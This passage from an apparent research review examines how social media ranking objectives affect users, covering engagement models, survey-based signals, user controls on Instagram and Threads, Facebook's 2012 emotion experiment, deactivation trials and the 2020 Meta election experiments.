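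The pool of posts limits what the simulation can show. Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce, and a platform with thousands of candidates might find more. But the simulation used each reader's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict for nearly every post.

### Why behaviour can mislead

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model on the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips and wishes they had stopped halfway. A host who judges by how fast the food disappears will refill the bowl, because they can't tell this case from one where the guest ate salad and would be happy to have more. In the model, the platform only wants to make its users happy, so whatever goes wrong comes from inferring what they want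 from their behaviour.

Each user in the model has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets value from posts until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can step in. Three numbers describe the posts:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while its interest lasts, on a scale where 1 is the value of doing something else with the time.
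- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − 1 from each. After that the user keeps scrolling on impulse for another p/(1 − p) posts on average and loses 1 on each. Adding the phases together gives

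posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The reflective self does not open the app if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 2, q is 0.8, and the platform makes its posts increasingly moreish.

| p | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

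Viewing doubles while the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

Better posts can increase viewing by just as much. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user again views ten posts but now gains 10. A company that records only the length of visits would see the same number in both cases. In mixed cases, where moreish posts are also more enjoyable, the benefit rises with viewing up to a point and then falls.

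The model shows what can happen but has no data on how often real feeds are in the bad case. It also assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how a visit will go. People who underestimate how long they will scroll would keep coming back even when the visits leave them worse off.

Some kinds of engagement seem to be a worse guide to users' values than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely each kind of engagement matched X users' values. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, likes scored 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and reposts scored 0.41 and 0.28. Replies scored −0.07 and 0.06, which is close to no relation. These figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people. If they hold up, a company could bring its feed closer to users' values by giving replies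 less weight, without surveying them.

### What companies have learned about other signals

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so how often people return should be better evidence of benefit than how long they stay. According to Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* (2023), executives care most about long-run retention, or whether people keep using the service, and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. But high retention doesn't show that people benefit much, since the user in the table keeps returning as long as a visit is worth slightly more than nothing.

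Cunningham later helped run a workshop for 18 people from seven large platforms, several universities and a research institute. The resulting paper, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues' *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), draws on their experience and on leaked and published documents. Participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than a chronological feed. Most also thought a company could retain even more by adding other signals.

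The best public evidence concerns quality ratings, which score a post the same way for every viewer. Some scores come from paid raters and others from trained classifiers. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse test, removing several quality terms from its ranking, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies usually test a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, and in both cases a test that short would probably have made the worse feed look better.

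Surveys come closer to measuring what users say they want. A platform asks a small random sample of users a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The predicted answer becomes a term in the value model. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* includes such a term, the likelihood that a user would click "Interested" if Instagram offered the choice. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys.

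Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so its model captured about 4% of the variation in them. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several companies said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

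People rarely press the buttons for hiding or rejecting a post. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook used these reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, its "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common. Some users press these buttons to make their opponents' posts less visible, so some platforms limit the effect any one person can have.

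None of these signals measures whether people's lives go better, which was Facebook's stated aim in 2018. When the company surveyed 100,000 people, it found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group it had kept on the old one for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Because the survey compared readers, it could not detect the effects of changes in what politicians and publishers wrote.

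### Asking for topics in words

In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", a tool that lets users state their preferences directly. It shows them an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram associates with them and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. The tool first covered only Reels and reached the main feed in June 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has since updated. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* quotes a post explaining the reasoning by Adam Mosseri, who announced Facebook's 2018 change and now runs Instagram. He wrote that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but recommendations have taken over and "you don't really get to tell it what you want".

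Instagram's tool accepts topics and little else. Bell (2026) recounted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that it returned no results when a reporter asked for more posts from accounts she followed. A user can ask for more running and less politics, but apparently not for calmer posts about politics. Instagram's announcement does not mention any change to the weights, so the most engaging running videos may still come first.

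Threads launched "Dear Algo" in February 2026. A user publishes a post that begins with those words and names a topic, and their feed adjusts for three days, according to 9to5Mac. Anyone can read a request posted from a public profile, which might deter someone who wants to see fewer posts about dieting. Meta has not disclosed how much weight a request carries against other signals, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Leech's *How to train your algorithm* describes a test at YouTube and similar plans at X, where users would make requests to the chatbot Grok.

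Meta does not appear to have published figures on how many people use either tool. Social Media Today's writer predicted that people would not bother, and low use of older controls supports that prediction. Most platforms at Cunningham's workshop said that only a few percent of users touch any control beyond following accounts. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Defaults make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the "like" counts on posts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

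Companies can get more people to use these controls. One platform increased the use of a control as much as tenfold with prompts and better placement, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, reports that Instagram is testing new ways for users to reach its algorithm controls. But platform staff at a 2020 workshop put usage at one or two percent, and *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of the workshop, points out that even a tenfold increase would leave most people on the default settings. For most users, the default objective therefore matters more than the controls.

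### Objections to asking people

Economists have long trusted behaviour over surveys, because people's answers may not predict what they do, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Companies run into both problems. "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" get noticeably different answers. On five-point scales nearly everyone picks 4 or 5, so YouTube introduced a scale that runs from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding". Participants in the Twitter audit may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy a political fight. But if they had answered mainly to look good, they would presumably also have rejected attacks on their opponents, which the third feed kept.

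Milli and colleagues reply that a value model can include both kinds of evidence. Surveys also have an advantage over clicks because the platform picks respondents at random, so a small group of very active users cannot dominate the results as they can with likes and replies.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. Someone who scrolls through jokes after a hard day at work might disagree, and might resent a company that withheld the jokes for the sake of their reflective self. But a company that ranks by engagement also favours one self over the other, and does so without asking users, whereas a survey at least lets that person say they want the jokes.

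Quality ratings are more open to the charge, because the company's raters decide for everybody. A company can also use surveys to justify a decision it has already made. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world", and former employees have said it chose this question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision to rank some posts lower. Outsiders who want to know what a survey-based feed is built to maximize would therefore need to see the survey questions as well as the ranking weights.

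## Facebook's emotion experiment and the studies of people who left

Participants in the Twitter audit reported how each post made them feel, but nobody tested whether changing their feeds would change their mood. Facebook had run a similar test eleven years earlier. For one week in January 2012, it withheld some emotional posts from hundreds of thousands of users without telling them, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. Since then, several research teams, including one at Meta, have run a blunter test by having people leave a platform and asking how they felt. The effects in both kinds of study are small.

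### What Facebook withheld

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported Facebook's emotion experiment. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his co-authors came from Cornell University. The 689,003 participants all used Facebook in English. A word-counting program called LIWC classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. It classed 46.8% of posts as positive and 22.4% as negative.

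One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a person in the first group loaded their feed, Facebook skipped each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, set by the person's user ID. A skipped post could still appear on another visit, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Each group had a control group whose members lost a similar share of all posts at random. If someone lost 10% of positive posts, which was 4.68% of all their posts, the matching control lost 4.68% of posts at random.

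The researchers then measured what percentage of the words in people's own status updates were positive or negative.

| | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts in the feed | −0.10 points (0.02 SD) | +0.04 points (about 0.01 SD) |
| Fewer negative posts in the feed | +0.06 points (0.008 SD) | −0.07 points (0.02 SD) |

The paper reports an effect of 0.001 standard deviations for the rise in negative words, which looks like a misprint because its own test statistic implies about 0.01. Either way, the effects are tiny. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so a drop of 0.10 percentage points in positive words means one fewer positive word for every five people.

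The change in how much people wrote was easier to see. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. On average, people also wrote less cheerfully when they saw fewer positive posts, which went against a popular worry of the time that friends' good news makes people feel worse about their own lives.

### Word counts and consent

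Critics doubted that counting words can measure mood. Both "I'm not having a great day" and a sarcastic "great, another parking ticket" contain a positive word. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported well-being and physiological measures. Random assignment also helps, because if the program misclassifies posts equally often in both groups, its errors make a real effect harder to detect but do not create a false one.

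The harder problem is that people do not write everything they feel. Someone whose feed is full of bad news may hold back their holiday photos out of tact, without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argued that their result was more than mimicry because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words, but tact would explain that too. The experiment shows that the feed changed what people wrote, which makes it plausible that their feelings changed too.

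Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) looked for the same contagion without altering anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, they found that rainfall changed the emotional wording of Facebook users' updates, and also the wording of their friends in other cities where it was not raining. This supports the idea that emotional wording spreads, but like Facebook's experiment, the study relies on what people wrote.

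The other criticism was that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. The paper said that all users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects. He stood by the decision to publish, but said it was a matter of concern that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Kramer apologized for the anxiety the work had caused.

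In Facebook's defence, the test was short and mild, and the company constantly tests ranking changes on people who have not agreed to them. But if omitting posts for a week requires consent because it might affect people's moods, then so does permanently changing the ranking's objective for every user, as Facebook did in 2018.

Secrecy had one scientific advantage. Because participants did not know about the experiment, their expectations about its effects could not change what they felt or reported. Such expectations can affect studies of people who leave a platform, because those people know they have left.

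### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). The people who left reported feeling better, and those who had felt worse at the start benefited more.

Two of the same economists then helped run a trial about 20 times as large. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited people who spent at least 15 minutes a day on one of the two platforms. They randomly chose 27% of participants and offered them $150 to stay off that platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest got $25 for staying off for only the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five more weeks away. Paying both groups to leave reduces the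 risk that one group would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

Participants said before and after the study how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. The researchers combined the three answers into one index.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in the index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
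| Where the median user would end up | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Change in time on that app per day | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in time on all phone apps per day | −9 minutes | close to none |

The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but not after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The experiment measured 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and with that many, some will appear significant by chance.

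People disagree about whether these numbers are large. After a post on X presented the findings as shocking, Reason magazine (2025) replied that the study found little evidence of harm. It also noted that eight of the 27 authors were Meta researchers, although the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, and leaving Facebook improved it by about a fifth as much. Participants in the control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, and leaving either platform offset roughly half of that drop or more.

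The average improvement is also smaller than in earlier work. Seven previous trials lasting at least a week found improvements of 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The smallest and largest came from trials with about 150 people or fewer, which can easily produce a large effect or none by chance. Allcott and colleagues also compared heavy and light users in their own data, the usual alternative to an experiment, and sometimes got an effect in the wrong direction.

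Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that the researchers' weighting cannot correct. The most striking subgroup result, an improvement of 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. It matches what many people already feared about Instagram, but the difference between young women and the other groups falls just short of statistical significance.

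### The study Meta did not publish

Meta ran its own study of people who left Facebook in 2020, under the code name Project Mercury. Lawyers for American school districts described it in a November 2025 court filing, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta kept quiet, it would be acting like tobacco companies had over cigarettes.

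Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Morris in *Allegations against Meta*, Stone wrote that the study had found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. In a fuller explanation quoted by LegalReader, he said the study was a pilot designed to find a way around such expectations, and that Meta did not continue because the pilot had failed to do so.

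This reasonable objection applies to every study of people who left, including the one that eight Meta researchers later co-wrote. But nobody outside the case can check whether it explains Mercury's results. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) reported that the documents were still largely out of public view in July 2026, and press accounts of the filing give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. The findings are in the same direction as those of the published trials, so they add little to what is known about mood.

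The studies are better evidence of how much outsiders can expect to learn from companies. A senior Meta data analyst has since told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because people will misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. His concern was reasonable, given the headlines about the 2025 trial. But when a company publishes only some of its results, outsiders get a distorted picture, even if each published study is sound.

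### Asking people to cut down

The trials of 2026 have not settled much. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies by Andrea Howard of Carleton University and her students, who asked people to use social media less but did not remove their access. In the first three, they told some of 644 iPhone users under 30 to keep to a limit, generally 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Participants had been averaging nearly three hours a day. Only 10% of those given a limit kept to it for even one week. In the fourth study, of 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half exceeded it every day. Well-being did not improve in any of the four studies.

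These studies show that telling people to use social media less does not work when they have no particular wish to change. They cannot show what using it less would do, because so few participants cut back. They were also small. With 229 people in two equal groups, the margin of error is about 0.26 SD, more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook.

A much larger trial may help. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial of reduced social media use with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, with data collection scheduled for 2026. *Nature* provisionally accepted the paper before any results were available, so a null finding would still be published. If half the participants cut down, the margin of error for the whole sample would be about 0.04 SD, small enough to detect an effect like Facebook's.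 For a single country it would be around 0.2 SD, so only large differences between countries would be detectable.

### What leaving takes away

Studies of people who left Facebook cannot show how much of the harm comes from the ranking objective, because leaving removes more than the ranked feed. People who leave also lose birthday reminders, the local buy-and-sell group, like counts and the habit of checking, and they spend the time on something else. A change of ranking alters only which posts they see.

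Studies of people who left Facebook do not even set an upper limit on the harm done by its ranking of posts. Suppose that keeping up with friends on Facebook improves people's mood by 0.05 SD and that the ranking worsens it by 0.11 SD. Leaving would then improve mood by 0.06 SD, but staying with a harmless ranking would improve it by 0.11 SD. Or suppose that the ranking has no effect and that comparing oneself with classmates worsens mood by 0.06 SD. Leaving would again improve mood by 0.06 SD, even though changing the ranking would not help.

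Some evidence favours the second explanation. Facebook spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the timing to estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, as Allcott and colleagues note, so a social network can apparently make people feel worse without ranking posts.

People who left Instagram in a 2020 trial spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, so the trial largely compared one ranked feed with several others. If engagement ranking does similar damage on all of them, the trial would have missed most of it.

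Facebook's 2012 experiment is the only one in this section that changed only the selection of posts, and it changed people's wording by at most 0.02 SD. Facebook also compared its 2018 ranking with the old one for six months and found no difference in general well-being. A later experiment that switched on X's ranked feed found no difference either. So far, the choice of posts seems to have less effect on how the average reader feels than whether they use the platform at all.

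Like any experiment on some of a platform's users, these trials don't measure its effect on what politicians and newspapers publish, or on the people around each participant. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares the second omission to studying one person who quits smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers, and who still breathes everyone else's smoke. Someone who quits social media while their friends stay still has friends who show them posts, pass on their anxiety or make their plans online. All of this would change if everyone left. Felton also notes that most trials measure the effect of a few weeks away after years of use, whereas the public argument is about taking up social media and using it for years.

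Felton writes about teenagers, and Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm to them is large enough to show up in whole populations. Felton's reasoning also applies to adults. It implies that a small effect in a trial is compatible with a large effect on society, but isn't evidence of one. Facebook's arrival at colleges is the closest thing here to a test of this, since it reached whole campuses at once. The estimated effect there was larger than in the 2025 trial, but by less than 50%, and the product was very different.

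### Small effects on a billion people

Kramer and colleagues ended by arguing that, because so many people used Facebook, even an effect of 0.001 SD would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates per day in early 2013. People have used this argument ever since. The same multiplication looks more impressive with the 2025 results. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, leaving improved answers by 0.038 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", which would be 38 million people among a billion users.

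A shift of 0.038 is also about 1% of the scale. It does not confirm Vendrov and Nixon's guess of 1%, because participants answered questions about their whole lives and the trial compared using the platform with not using it.

The shift could also matter most to people who are already struggling, but a barely noticeable change in each person can move millions out of the group counted as distressed. If the unhappiest 5% of users count as seriously distressed, answers follow a bell curve, and everyone improves by 0.06 SD, that share falls to 4.4%, or about 6 million fewer distressed people in a billion. Each of those 6 million has moved only 0.06 SD, from just below an arbitrary line to just above it.

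The average also hides who bears the harm. Each of these invented populations has an average loss of 0.06 SD from being on the platform:

| Who is affected | How much |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.06 SD worse |
| 6% of users | 1 SD worse |
| 20% of users, and another 50% | 0.8 SD worse, and 0.2 SD better |

In the first population, probably nobody would notice. In the second, 60 million people in every billion are much worse off, by enough to move a person from the middle of the population to the 16th percentile. A company could do far more good there by finding and helping those people than by adjusting everybody's feed. In the third, a change that helps the people who are harmed might reduce the benefit to a larger number of others.

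The 2025 trial offers some evidence on which of these is closest to the truth. The benefit of leaving did not differ significantly between heavy and light users, or between people who felt good and people who felt bad at the start, so the larger gains for unhappier people in the 2018 trial did not clearly reappear. The platform could still harm a small group drawn from all of those categories. Researchers could look for such a group by comparing the spread of answers among people who stayed on the platform and people who left. In the second population, the standard deviation would be about 3% larger among those who stayed, a difference that a trial of this size might detect.

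Multiplying a small effect across many users also multiplies any error in the estimate. If participants felt 0.05 SD better simply because they expected to, most of the Facebook effect would disappear, and so would most of the 38 million. No trial in which people know they have left can fully exclude an error of that size. The 2012 experiment avoided this problem because its participants didn't know they were in it, but it measured the words in their posts rather than how they felt.

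The argument from scale is more useful as advice to someone choosing an objective. A company that ranks posts for a billion people has to pick some formula, and it already considers a half-percent change in viewing time worth knowing about. If another formula would improve people's mood by 0.02 SD with no downside, the company should use it, even though no single user could tell the difference.

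## Facebook and Instagram in 2020: altering the feed did not move political attitudes

The trial that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 presidential election was part of a larger joint project by Meta researchers and outside academics. In three other experiments from the project, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, people stayed on the platforms and the researchers changed which posts they saw. Their feeds changed a good deal, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarization.

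### Who controlled the research

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues to join them. Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company. As in the trial of people who left, they had the final say and Meta could not block publication. The researchers also preregistered the work: before they had the data, they filed a plan of what they would measure and how (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). This makes it harder to present a chance effect as the main result.

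Meta kept the raw, user-level data. The academics checked code and watched over shared screens while Meta's staff ran the analyses. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) says that Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who was the project's independent observer, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that some academics had wanted to invent and test new ways of changing the platforms, but Meta would not allow it. The experiments could show what happens when Facebook removes or restricts its usual ranking, but not whether ranking for a better objective would do any good.

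Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission". He also reported that Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them before the project's other papers. The experiments were the quickest to analyse, so the order isn't proof that Meta was trying to shape news coverage.

### Three altered feeds

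Andrew Guess of Princeton led two of the experiments. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, a random group on each platform got a chronological feed and spent substantially less time on that platform. Dean Eckles, in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, suggests that the decline reinforced itself over the three months, because people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and have less reason to log in. Like the people who left Instagram, those with a chronological feed shifted some of their time to other ranked feeds. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

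On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw almost 50% less uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from a base of about 3%. This is probably because Facebook's ranking took account of quality as well as engagement, and a chronological feed ignores both. A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most often. A company that switched off ranking to protect its users could therefore expose them to more misinformation.

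Guess's other experiment removed every reshared post from some people's feeds, in a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users. Facebook's researchers had found in 2019 that misinformation and toxicity were especially common among reshares. Without reshares, people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. Their knowledge of the news was also about 0.07 standard deviations lower, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary of the paper, notes some uncertainty about whether this difference would hold for all users.

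Nyhan and colleagues tested whether echo chambers on Facebook affect political attitudes. A Facebook program estimated the political leaning of each user, friend, group and Page (a public profile that users can follow). Facebook then lowered the rank of all posts from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical posts, for a random half of the participants. On a typical day, people with the altered feed saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group.

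The table shows the Facebook results. In the control group, 53.7% of posts came from like-minded sources and 20.7% from sources on the opposing political side.

| | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 23,000 | about 23,000 | 23,377 |
| Posts from like-minded sources | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from the other side | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
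| Untrustworthy content | up by more than two-thirds | down | down by about a quarter |
| Time on Facebook | substantially less | about 5% less | no significant change |
| Affective polarization | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

### How small an effect the experiments could detect

The chronological-feed experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 0.032 SD on affective polarization, or about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 20 points. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight outcomes, including affective polarization, how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims that suited their side. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was 0.056 SD, in the direction of people's votes and opinions of candidates matching their ideology more closely, and it was not significant either. They ruled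 out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on all eight outcomes. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans or people with low digital literacy, and none of those 272 estimates was significant.

Germano and colleagues estimated an effect of about 0.12 SD in Italy after Facebook changed its feed's objective in 2018. These limits are tight enough that the experiments should have detected an effect of that size on American readers, provided it faded within weeks once the feed changed. The results are also evidence against the more alarming versions of François Chollet's warning that whoever controls a feed can control opinion, although nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade anyone.

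Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of effect. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, and news 6.7%. People also hear about politics from television and friends, and are hard to persuade during a presidential campaign. Participants also partly resisted the change, as those who saw fewer posts from their own side were more likely to like, share or comment on the ones they did see.

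*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, found a similar result. The samples were 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political advertisements for the six weeks before the election. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns had aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters, so many of the people who saw them needed little persuading.

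Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* objects that general attitudes are too stable to shift when a feed changes, and recommends also asking people about specific experiences with content. The Twitter audit asked such questions, and its participants did feel worse about their political opponents after reading posts from the ranked feed. This is compatible with the 2020 results, because a post may irritate someone for a minute without changing how they answer a survey weeks later. But people who worry about polarization are mostly concerned with lasting attitudes, which the 2020 surveys measured.

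The three-month experiments cannot settle how much Facebook's ranking contributed to the long-term rise in polarization. Levi Boxell and colleagues estimated that affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.08 SD between 1978 and 2020, an average of about 0.006 SD every three months. If ranking had been adding to polarization at that rate, and switching it off merely stopped the growth, the effect would have been too small for the experiments to detect. But between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, which is a reason to doubt that ranking was the main cause.

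Meta drew a broader conclusion. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023) wrote as the company's president of global affairs that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. The journal *Science*, which published Guess's papers, objected to this interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal and told Hendrix that no serious researcher blames social media alone.

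### The emergency measures

In November 2020 Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. They took effect midway through the experiments and altered the ordinary feed used as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess's paper on chronological feeds had not reported these changes. In separate Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until the following March.

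Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of this gap may be due to Facebook's emergency measures. By a rough calculation, if the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% from election day on (51 of the experiment's 91 days) and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would still have been about 32%. The direction of the finding therefore probably holds, but the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Facebook's measures from everything else that changed after the election.

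The measures may also have affected the result on attitudes. People answered the post-election surveys while Facebook was holding back rumours about fraud, so the ranked feed used for comparison may have been less divisive than usual.

The original researchers replied that their conclusions stood and that they had always described their results as a comparison with the ranking Facebook used at the time. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. The editor decided that no correction was warranted but, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, was concerned about people citing the paper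 with another election coming.

The dispute exposed a weakness in any study of this kind. The researchers had to commit to their plans in advance, but Facebook did not have to register changes to its ranking, and outsiders still do not know exactly when most of the 63 changes happened or what effect they had. The ranking has also changed since the experiments, so even a precise estimate from them may describe a feed that no longer exists. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news became less visible on Facebook in the years that followed.

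### Three months after years of use

Most participants had used Facebook for years before the researchers changed their feeds. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare such experiments to asking people who have long used the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would remain about as fluent, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. Someone who came to despise the other party over a decade of reading Facebook may not warm to it after three months of different posts. The ranking may also have led people to follow partisan accounts, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. A later experiment on X supports this explanation.

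Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot capture the effects of earlier use. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded posts rather than adding more, and that adding more might have had a larger effect. They found no sign that the results differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook. This is some evidence against the objection that earlier use had already shaped people's views, since newer users' views might be less settled, but by 2020 even many newer users would have spent years on other platforms.

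Wagner thought the timing also made an effect harder to find, because polarization is hardest to reduce during an election. He said the experiments would ideally have begun two Januaries before the vote, with some people starting early and others late, but the academics didn't get the opportunity until the spring of 2020.

### Changing one person's feed and changing everyone's

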